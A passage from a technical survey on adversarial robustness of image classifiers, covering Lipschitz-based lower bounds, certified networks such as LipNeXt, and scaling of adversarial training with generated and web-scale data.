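This does not always mean that a model needs 4,000 parameters per example. A function with L = 1 can change by at most 0.2 across the cluster, so it cannot fit labels of both +1 and −1 exactly, however many parameters it has. With L = 20, a scaled-down version of the cone construction fits them using about 40 parameters per example. A smaller cluster therefore raises the L needed for exact fits. The larger effective dimension matters for partial fits with a small ε.

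### Perturbations that leave the data manifold

An attacker can move an input off the surface where the data lie. If CIFAR-10 has 26 intrinsic dimensions, then on average less than 1% of a random perturbation's squared length is along that surface. A robust model must therefore give the right answers on inputs unlike any in its training set.

Suppose every input (u, v) has v = 0, with u equal to 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The scores u and u + 100v are equal on all these inputs, so no amount of data from this distribution can distinguish them. But changing v from 0 to −0.01 at the input (1, 0) brings the second score to zero. The scores have Lipschitz constants of 1 and about 100, so a low enough limit on L would rule out the fragile second score.

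Perturbations off the surface need not raise the number of examples much. Suppose an input has a training example of its own class within distance t, and an attacker moves it by ρ in any direction. It is then at most t + ρ from that example and at least s − ρ from every example of another class, so the nearest-neighbour classifier is right whenever t + 2ρ < s. The number of examples needed to come within t of most inputs depends on the intrinsic dimension k, because the inputs are all on the surface before the attacker moves them. Allowing perturbations off the surface requires a smaller t but leaves the exponent at k.

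A network needs information beyond the data to behave like a nearest-neighbour classifier. Training has to supply that information, for example by limiting L or by adding perturbed copies of each image with the original label.

### How large a network must be

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network with about Nd parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can achieve low robust error on N training examples from separated classes. Achieving low robust error on new examples can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes.

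The construction starts with a d-dimensional cube of side 1 and a grid of points on its middle slice. With a spacing of ¼, there are 4^(d−1) points. Each point moves slightly up or down, which determines its class. Checking whether a point is above or below the slice gives perfect ordinary accuracy, but an attacker can push any point across the slice. A robust classifier therefore cannot rely on height and has to store a separate label for almost every grid point. A network's parameter count limits how many labellings it can produce, so some labellings require a very large network.

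The proven minimum number of parameters is of order s^(−(d−1)/6), where s is the spacing. If we ignore the unspecified constant, a spacing of ¼ gives about 10³⁰⁸ parameters at the pixel dimension, d = 3,072, but only about 10,000 at d = 41, Pope and colleagues' estimate for ImageNet. The bound is therefore an obstacle at the pixel dimension but practically none at the estimated dimension.

Li and colleagues also consider data on a k-dimensional manifold and summarise their results as exponential in k from both sides. With distance measured by the largest pixel difference, their lower bound is of order

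(s√(d/k))^(−k/2),

for manifolds whose Ricci curvature is nowhere negative. This exceeds 1 only if s is below √(k/d). For CIFAR-10 with k = 26, that limit is 0.092, while the separation that Yang and colleagues measured is 0.212. The lower bound therefore gives no information about data like these, unless the intrinsic dimension is above about 138.

The manifold upper bound still depends on d, since its base contains √d and its exponent is of order k log d. For CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 0.031, setting the unknown constants to 1 gives about 10⁵⁹⁹ parameters, compared with about 10³⁴⁵⁶ without a manifold. The manifold bound also covers only perturbed inputs that stay on the manifold, so it does not establish robustness to ordinary pixel changes.

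Combining their result for training examples with the packing limit of Gottlieb and colleagues gives a bound that covers all perturbations. Suppose we choose N inputs so that every other input is within t of a chosen one. If t is below s, each input must have the same label as the chosen input near it. A network with about Nd parameters can be correct everywhere within t + ρ of the chosen inputs, provided t + ρ is below s/4. It is then robust at every input to any perturbation of size up to ρ. For CIFAR-10, t can be about 0.022. If the doubling dimension is 26, N is at most about 10⁵¹, which gives a network of about 10⁵⁴ parameters, ignoring logarithms. This is still far too large to build, but the exponent is now the intrinsic dimension, and covering perturbations that leave the data surface adds only a factor of d. The true minimum could be much smaller, since the construction uses nothing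 about the labels except their separation.

### How far the answer moves

The table shows how the choice of dimension affects both kinds of bound. The second column gives nd for ImageNet's 1.4 × 10⁷ images. The last two columns give the packing threshold ½(D/2s)ᵈ at two illustrative separations.

| Dimension | Parameters, nd | Examples, s/D = 0.4 | Examples, s/D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 9 | 6.1 × 10⁸ |
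| 40 | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 3,762 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 152 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8.8 × 10¹⁰⁵ |
| 2,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹⁹³ | 4.4 × 10¹³⁹⁷ |

The parameter estimate grows only in proportion to the dimension, so going from 40 dimensions to 2,000, roughly the figure that Bubeck and Sellke assumed for ImageNet, multiplies it by 50. This increase reverses the earlier comparison with existing networks, which had up to 10⁹ parameters. Under the weaker Poincaré condition, the estimate n√d rises only from 8.9 × 10⁷ to 6.3 × 10⁸ and stays below 10⁹.

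The packing threshold changes far more. At 40 dimensions, reducing the separation from 0.4 to 0.1 of the diameter raises the threshold from a few thousand examples to more than 10²⁷. The two estimates of MNIST's dimension, about 13 and up to 152, give thresholds of 9 and 2.7 × 10¹⁴ at a separation of 0.4. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so whether the bound is trivial or impossible to meet depends on the estimator.

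CIFAR-10's pixel values run from 0 to 1, so its diameter is at most 1 when distance means the largest pixel difference, and the measured separation makes s/D at least 0.212. If we take s/D to be exactly 0.212 and treat the data as a ball, the threshold is about 35,000 examples in 13 dimensions, fewer than the 50,000 in the training set, and 2.4 billion in 26 dimensions. Both dimensions come from Pope and colleagues' estimator, which gives 13 with 3 neighbours and 26 with 20. Since networks do learn CIFAR-10 from 50,000 images, a dimension of 26 or more would mean that its labels are far more regular than the coin tosses in the packing argument.

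## How have certified Lipschitz networks responded to more data and parameters?

Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 1 give direct evidence on these questions because they certify a distance for every test image. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 has risen from 58.4% for a 2021 network, as listed in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023), to 81.7% in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Better designs, larger networks and computer-generated training images all contributed.

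### Layers that preserve distances

The layer product can be a loose bound even when every layer has constant 1. Suppose one layer halves the second coordinate of a two-dimensional input and the next layer halves the first. Each has constant 1, but together they halve every vector, so the true constant is ½. After 32 such layers, the true constant is 1/65,536 while the layer product is still 1, so the certified distances are 65,536 times too short. Hu and colleagues suspect that such looseness builds up in deep networks and leaves them unable to fit their data.

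Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they only rotate or reflect their input, which preserves all distances. Any product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. In two dimensions, a rotation matrix has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), and training can change θ without affecting the Lipschitz constant.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep larger matrices orthogonal. Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, which makes the matrix only approximately orthogonal. Parameterisation computes an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted numbers, as the formula with θ does, and repeats the computation at every training step. Manifold optimisation starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step.

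The activation function also matters, as the example of |x| showed, so most certified networks use GroupSort, which preserves lengths, instead of ReLU. ReLU can also work if each layer adds its output to its input (a residual connection). Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. They know of no such result for functions with several outputs.

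For an ordinary trained network, semidefinite programming, a convex optimisation method, can give a tighter bound than the layer product because it considers all the layers together. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of activations, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. Splitting the problem into one condition per layer takes less computation, but they show that the best value for each layer is then its squared spectral norm. Multiplying these values gives the square of the layer product, so the split version is no tighter than the layer product.

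### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt represents an image as a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers whose length is the network's width. It passes the grid through a series of blocks, and each block does the following:

- It adds a learned number to each list to mark its position.
- It multiplies each list by an orthogonal matrix, moves a quarter of the resulting numbers to neighbouring positions, and then multiplies by the inverse matrix.
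- It multiplies each list by a second orthogonal matrix, adds a learned offset, and takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the numbers.

None of these steps can increase a distance. The shifts replace convolutions, which combine each value with weighted copies of its neighbours. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson state that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. This is true when the grid is large enough, and five positions in each direction are enough for a three-by-three convolution. It can fail on smaller grids. On a ring of three positions, for example, the weights −⅓, ⅔ and ⅔ also preserve distances. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

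Training uses manifold optimisation and approximates each small rotation with a short series. The approximation errors accumulate, so the method resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data. This is fast enough for very large networks. On the same hardware, a billion-parameter network trained this way takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, a convolutional network from 2025 with 86 million parameters, takes 10.5 minutes.

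The table gives accuracy followed by certified accuracy at 36/255, for networks trained without generated images. M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.

| Dataset | BRONet | Smaller LipNeXt | Larger LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6% / 70.6% (68M) | 81.5% / 71.2% (64M) | 85.0% / 73.2% (256M) |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% / 40.2% (68M) | 53.3% / 41.3% (64M) | 57.4% / 44.1% (256M) |
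| Tiny-ImageNet | 41.2% / 29.0% (75M) | 42.5% / 32.0% (64M) | 45.5% / 35.0% (256M) |
| ImageNet | 49.3% / 37.6% (86M) | 55.9% / 40.3% (1B) | 57.0% / 41.2% (2B) |

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained separate ImageNet networks for a radius of 1. The one with two billion parameters has an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. LiResNet, the earlier network they compare it with, has 51 million parameters, an accuracy of 18.8% and a certified accuracy of 14.2%.

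### Limits of the results

These radii are small. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, changes each value by 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even so, the largest LipNeXt certifies fewer than a quarter of the test images at that radius.

A larger LipNeXt is not better at every radius. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, its certified accuracy is 45.9% with 64 million parameters and 43.3% with 256 million. AOL, an older network, reaches 49.0% at that radius, but its accuracy on unperturbed images is only 71.6%.

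The certificates also assume exact arithmetic. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, so Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the computation. They describe a study of an older certification program whose flaws led it to report a certified accuracy of 98.42% on MNIST at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded more often than would be possible if the reported accuracy were correct.

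Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each image, can certify more images than a Lipschitz network. In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Hu and colleagues (2023), the best smoothing method reached 79.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, and their Lipschitz network reached 69.5%. But smoothing has a small probability of giving a wrong guarantee and needs thousands of predictions per image. A Lipschitz network needs only one, which makes it practical for larger tasks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) certifies pixel-by-pixel labels for street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

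### Width and depth

To study the effect of size, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certified it at a radius of 1. The table shows the results for networks with 32 blocks.

| Width | Approximate parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64M | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 130M | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256M | 45.8% | 26.2% |
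| 2,896 | 512M | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1B | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the parameters adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, and the gains do not shrink over this range.

Extra depth seems to help less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rises from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.9% with 64, then stays at 26.8% with 128. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 blocks gave the best result, 30.0%, and the other depths gave between 28.6% and 29.6%. However, the network with 128 blocks and a width of 2,048 scores 26.8% in the first comparison and 28.9% in the second. That 2.1-point gap is larger than the 1.4-point range across depths at a billion parameters, so neither the best depth nor the levelling off is certain.

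Parameter count is also a poor predictor of certified accuracy across different designs. On Tiny-ImageNet, at a perturbation radius of 36/255, an older network called SLL reaches 23.2% certified accuracy with 1.1 billion parameters, while LipNeXt reaches 32.0% with 64 million.

### More training images

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured the effect of real data by training 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made more passes through the smaller subsets so that training used the same computation for every network. Each doubling of the number of images added about 5 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Increasing computation alone helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

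One of their networks reached 61.7% on the full dataset. If each doubling of the data kept adding 5 points, reaching 90% would take about 50 times as many images, or 2.5 million. It may take more, because certified accuracy on MNIST levelled off as it approached 100%.

Researchers have tried to make up for the shortage of photographs by generating images with diffusion models. The table compares certified accuracy at 36/255 with and without the generated images. The first network, an enlarged LiResNet by Hu and colleagues, was trained on three generated images for every real one.

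| Network | Dataset | Real images only | With generated images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 69.2% | 78.1% | 8.9 |
| Enlarged LiResNet | CIFAR-100 | 39.0% | 50.1% | 11.1 |
| BRONet, 68M | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 78.3% | 7.7 |
| BRONet, 68M | CIFAR-100 | 40.2% | 49.1% | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256M | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 79.2% | 6.0 |
| LipNeXt, 256M | CIFAR-100 | 44.1% | 51.2% | 7.1 |
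| BRONet, 86M | ImageNet | 37.6% | 40.7% | 3.1 |

Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without generated images added 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a point of the largest LipNeXt trained without them, although LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson do not report an ImageNet result for the larger network trained with generated images.

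Hu and colleagues trained each diffusion model on the same training set as the classifier, so the generated images add no new photographs of the classes. They did use outside data to filter the images, discarding the fifth that a classifier pretrained on 940 million other pictures scored as least convincing. But filtering added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, so most of the gain came from the generated images. Training on generated images alone gave 75.4% on CIFAR-10, 6.2 points more than training on real images alone.

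Hu and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. In their view, a network with a strict Lipschitz limit uses much of its capacity on unusual images and on images close to another class, and adding easy images shifts more of that capacity to typical ones.

Another possibility is that the extra images reduce overfitting. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) supports this with an experiment on dropout, a standard method against overfitting. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, removing dropout from a certified network called SortNet lowered certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4%. With generated images, removing it raised certified accuracy from 41.3% to 41.8%, apparently because the extra images had made dropout unnecessary.

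### Underfitting and overfitting

Results on the training images help distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of data. Hu and colleagues say that certified networks tend to underfit and that even the larger LiResNet models could not overfit CIFAR-10.

Prach and Lampert show that 1-Lipschitz networks can overfit if they train long enough. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one for 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10, using a loss that penalizes narrow margins and leaving out the usual random changes to the images. Both networks fitted the training set robustly. The fully connected one had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius.

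Capacity was therefore not the main limit for these networks with 50,000 images. The underfitting that Hu and colleagues describe may come partly from shorter training and from random changes to the images, which make them harder to memorise. Prach and Lampert also built one 1-Lipschitz architecture that reaches either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the training loss. So the layers do not prevent the network from generalising, at least when it does not have to be robust.

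LipNeXt also overfits CIFAR-10. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that, without generated images, enlarging the network further raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 79.2% to 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.2% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100. Larger networks therefore help when there are enough images. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose with size even without generated images, but the paper reports only test accuracy, so it is unclear whether the smaller networks underfitted.

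### Why robust learning may need more images

Prach and Lampert explain the data requirement with a theorem whose construction resembles the grid of Li and colleagues, but they count examples instead of parameters. All but one of the input coordinates are randomly +1 or −1, and each combination of these values has a fixed label chosen by a coin toss. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label, and an attacker can set this number to zero.

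With 50,000 examples, their construction uses 23 coordinates, which gives 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations. The training set contains at most 1.2% of them, and every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%. A perfect robust classifier exists, but the number of examples needed to find it grows exponentially with the dimension.

To look for similar patterns in CIFAR-10, they sorted the 3,072 directions of the input space by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 directions with the most variation left only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. Using only the 1,024 directions with the least variation, which hold 0.02% of the variance, it reached about 39%.

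An attacker limited to 36/255, or about 0.14, can overwhelm the information in the last 1,024 directions. CIFAR-10 colour values typically differ from their average by about 0.25, which puts an image about 14 from the average image. In the last 1,024 directions alone, two images are typically only 0.28 apart, so moving each by 0.14 can make them identical in those directions. After removing only the first 512 directions, two images are still typically about 2.8 apart, so small variance alone does not rule out robust classification using the remaining directions. However, the differences that identify the class may be much smaller than 2.8.

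Another of their experiments kept the 16 directions with the most variation and removed the next 496. Ordinary accuracy was 86%, but robust accuracy was only 35%. The 16 directions contain about 72% of the variance, and a 1-Lipschitz network could certify 97% of the training images using them alone. But even an ordinary network restricted to them classified only 43% of test images correctly. As in the theorem, the large features are easy to memorise but generalise poorly, and the features that generalise well are small and fragile.

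### Comparison with the law of robustness

The universal law of robustness requires about nd parameters to fit noisy labels with L near 1. For CIFAR-10, nd is 1.5 × 10⁸ if d is the number of pixel values and 1.3 × 10⁶ if d is 26. For the usual ImageNet training set, which has about 1.28 million images rather than the 14 million in the earlier estimates, nd is 1.9 × 10¹¹ for the pixel dimension and 5.1 × 10⁷ for d = 40. LipNeXt's sizes, from 6.4 × 10⁷ to 2 × 10⁹, fall between the two ImageNet figures. Only about half of those parameters can vary independently, because an orthogonal matrix with W² entries has W(W − 1)/2 degrees of freedom.

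However, these figures ignore the units of the input. The law's usual form assumes that inputs lie about 1 from their centre, while CIFAR-10 images lie about 14 from theirs. To output ±1 and certify a radius ρ, a network needs L = 1/ρ. If pixel values varied independently with a typical deviation s, the isoperimetry constant c would be ds², and the law would require

p ≥ nd / (cL²) = n(ρ/s)²,

leaving out constants and logarithms. With s = 0.25 and ρ = 36/255, this is 0.32n, or about 16,000 parameters for CIFAR-10. That is fewer than the roughly n parameters needed to fit the labels at all, so at this radius the law adds nothing. For ImageNet with the same s and a radius of 1, it requires about 16n, or 20 million parameters. Correlations between pixels would lower this estimate, while tight clusters in the data would raise it.

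By this estimate, even the smallest LipNeXt is larger than the law requires, so the law does not explain why certified accuracy kept rising with width. As in the earlier MNIST comparison, the experiments measured performance on new images, which the law does not cover. They also cannot show that robustness requires large networks, since a better design may do as well with fewer parameters. On Tiny-ImageNet, switching from BRONet to a slightly smaller LipNeXt raised certified accuracy by 3.0 points, as much as quadrupling LipNeXt's size did.

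## How far have data and compute carried adversarial training?

Adversarial training gives no certificate of robustness, but researchers have tried it with far more data than they have used for certified training: hundreds of millions of generated images for CIFAR-10 and over a billion captioned photographs for ImageNet. These experiments are therefore the largest available test of whether a lack of data limits robust accuracy.

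In the CIFAR-10 results below, an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, unless the text says otherwise. Most of the results use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, also uses. A perturbation that these attacks miss could still fool the model, so true robust accuracy may be lower.

### Robust overfitting

Training an ordinary network for longer usually doesn't reduce its test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this isn't true of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the size of the training steps after 100 passes through the data. Robust test error soon fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, and it occurred on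 all four datasets they tried.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Early stopping avoids most of the damage from robust overfitting. The original form of adversarial training, stopped early, did as well as TRADES, whose published error of 43.4% also came from a network saved partway through training. Changing the network's size did not prevent robust overfitting, and penalties on the weights and random changes to the images worked no better than early stopping. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using test error, so the lowest errors in the table are slightly optimistic.

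Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that some large networks have almost no adversarial training error and still generalise well, if the quality of the data, the separation of the classes and the size of the perturbations meet certain conditions. The proof shows only that such networks exist, and training on 50,000 images evidently does not find them.

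### More images, real and generated

Extra images, even generated ones, largely remove robust overfitting. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to generate up to 50 million new ones. They then trained the same WideResNet, a common type of convolutional network, with different numbers of generated images, keeping the number of training passes the same.

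| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best point | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The loss from training too long shrinks from 9 points to less than 1 with 200,000 generated images, and disappears with 500,000. Beyond a million, extra images add little, partly because the runs were short. Each run processed 20 million images, counting repeats, and only about 14 million of these were generated, so it could not have used most of a collection of 50 million.

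Training for six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3% with 20 million generated images, but doubling the training time without generated images slightly lowered it.

The quality of the generated images matters too. Researchers measure it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the images' statistics with those of real images and is zero when they match. With a million images, lowering the FID from 35.5 to 1.8 raised robust accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4%.

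Before generated images became common, researchers added photographs from outside CIFAR-10, for example from the 80 million in Tiny Images. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces part of the RobustBench ranking. It lists the network that Carmon and colleagues trained this way in 2019 at 59.5%, and a 2020 method, adversarial weight perturbation, at 60.0% with outside photographs. The same method scored 56.2% without them, on a slightly larger network.

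The next table lists such results by date. Its last two rows come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
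|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outside photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Before 2023 | Outside photographs (best result) | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | 50 million generated | 95.8% | 75.0% |

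The five rows from 2020 to 2023 use the same WideResNet with 267 million parameters, so they are the easiest to compare. The generator improved between 2021 and 2023, which explains how 50 million images could do better than 100 million. The 2025 result comes from a vision transformer and a much longer training run.

### Why generated images do not count as new examples

As with the certified networks above, the generator was trained on the classifier's own training set of 50,000 labelled photographs. Generating images and then training on them is a single learning method with those photographs as its input, so n in the sample-size theorems is still 50,000.

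Those theorems apply to every method, including this one. If 50,000 photographs were too few for any method to exceed 57% robust accuracy, generated images could not have raised accuracy to 75%. At least 18 points of the earlier shortfall therefore came from the networks and how researchers trained them. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset may be too small for a standard convolutional network, and that could still be correct for the training methods of 2018.

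Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same transformer architecture on different mixtures of real and generated images. It reached 56.9% robust accuracy with real images alone and 73.6% with generated images alone, under a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The best mixture, with nine generated images for every real one, reached 73.8%.

The generator's architecture and training add assumptions about what images look like. Researchers developed both the generator and the classifiers on a dataset whose test images have been reused for years, so part of the gain may not carry over to new photographs.

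### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust performance depends on network size and on the number and quality of generated images. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. Almost every image appeared only once in a training run.

Write p for the number of parameters, g for the number of generated images and q for their FID. With the published constants, their main formula for the test loss is

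loss = 6.69 / p^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + q)^(−0.28) / g^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + q)^0.16.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the number of images grows. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The last term is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and images. Poor images raise the last term, and they make the second smaller because adding more of them helps less.

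The loss is the one used by TRADES, which combines ordinary and robust performance. To convert it to robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss.

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because it attacks every image before learning from it. An ordinary training step takes about as much compute as evaluating the network three times. With a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss, a step takes about as much as 27 evaluations, or nine times as much as an ordinary step. The total is about 7,822 · p · g arithmetic operations for these networks.

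The table gives the formulas' values for the best split of computation between p and g. The middle column is for the best generator in the study, which has an FID of 1.65, and the last column is for hypothetical perfect images.

| Arithmetic operations | Best existing generator | Perfect images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10²¹ | 74% | 78% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

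The first row is for the largest network they trained, which has 366 million parameters and processed 500 million images. Its robust accuracy was 73.7%, as the formula predicts. The formula also implied that the 2023 record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it had processed. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6%, compared with the record holder's 70.7%.

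Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This estimate assumes perfect images, and the formula's limit of 89.8% is below the 90.5% they estimate for people.

The limit near 90% depends on several extrapolations. No network in the study had a robust accuracy much above 74%, and no generator had an FID below 1.65. The straight line that converts loss to accuracy also has to hold far beyond the results it was fitted to. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, leaves a loss of 0.52 with perfect images, which the same line converts to a limit of 87%.

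The exponent 0.23 also includes the effect of longer training. The networks trained on almost every image once, so a larger g meant longer training as well as more images. In experiments by Wang, Pang and colleagues, longer training helped more than a fiftyfold increase in images did.

### When a perturbation changes what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues tested people to find out whether the predicted limit comes from the networks or from the images. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified these perturbed images and then the originals, and GPT-4 classified the perturbed ones.

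The people were right about 64% of the time on the perturbed images, 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The 90.5% estimate of human performance assumes that people would have classified all the other 7,371 images correctly.

The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images "invalid", meaning the original label no longer fit. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the perturbation had added features of another class. In the rest, the object had become unrecognisable.

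This directly tests whether classes overlap within the attack radius, one of the possible causes of lost accuracy discussed earlier. For these images they do, even though the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are nearly seven radii apart. That distance is only between existing photographs, and a perturbed image can look like a bird without being close to any bird in the dataset.

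However, overlap does not explain most of the network's errors, because people could still recognise 1,902 of the 2,629 images it got wrong. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. That leaves a gap of 17 points that better data, architectures or training could close.

The agreement between 90.5% for people and 89.8% in the scaling law is weaker evidence than it looks. Only three people were tested, all from the research team, and they also misclassified some of the originals. They faced an attack designed to fool the network, whereas the network in the scaling law faces an attack designed against it. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

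### A billion photographs

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of what happens when the amount of real information grows, which generated images can't show. It uses AdvXL, a method for adversarial training on web-scale data. The datasets range from ImageNet, with 1.28 million labelled photographs, to DataComp-1B, with about 1.3 billion captioned web images. The largest network has a billion parameters, compared with 200 million for the largest earlier ones.

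AdvXL saves computation by training first on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on larger images with a stronger attack. In a test on ImageNet, halving the width and height of the images in the first stage cut computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each perturbed image to its caption. The text encoder from CLIP, a model of images and their captions, turns the captions into lists of numbers.

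The largest network processed 5.12 billion small images, or about four passes through DataComp-1B, followed by 45 million larger ones. On ImageNet, its ordinary accuracy is 83.9%, and its robust accuracy is 71.0% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. That robust accuracy is 11.4 points above the previous record. The network also reaches 70.4% against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2, although its training included no such attacks.

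The record run used more data, a larger network and more training, so the 11.4 points do not measure the effect of data alone. Wang, Li and colleagues report with their released models that a smaller network reached 69.8% with the same data and training schedule, so the difference in network size accounts for 1.2 points.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that robust ImageNet models might need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. AdvXL reaches 71% robust accuracy with 10⁹, which suggests that networks of this size can be substantially robust on ImageNet. This does not contradict their law, because the network was trained on each image about four times and so may not have memorised much noise, and its global Lipschitz constant is unknown.

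### Results since 2024

Wu, Song and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 75.0%, based on their own evaluation. This is 1.3 points higher than the 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues give a larger improvement of 3.9 points because they compare their transformer with an earlier record of 71.07%. The transformer did not need early stopping, and extending its training from 2,000 to 10,000 passes raised its robust accuracy from 72.2% to 75.0%.

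The RobustBench ranking contains few recent results. A snapshot in *VanillaBench* (2026) lists 98 CIFAR-10 models for this attack, all published between 2018 and 2024. The lack of newer models could reflect how the ranking is maintained as much as a slowdown in research.

Newer papers use large models and datasets in other ways. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as well as its images. Training classifiers to match these representations consistently improved adversarial training across the datasets in the study. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests AdvXL networks as the image encoders of multimodal models.

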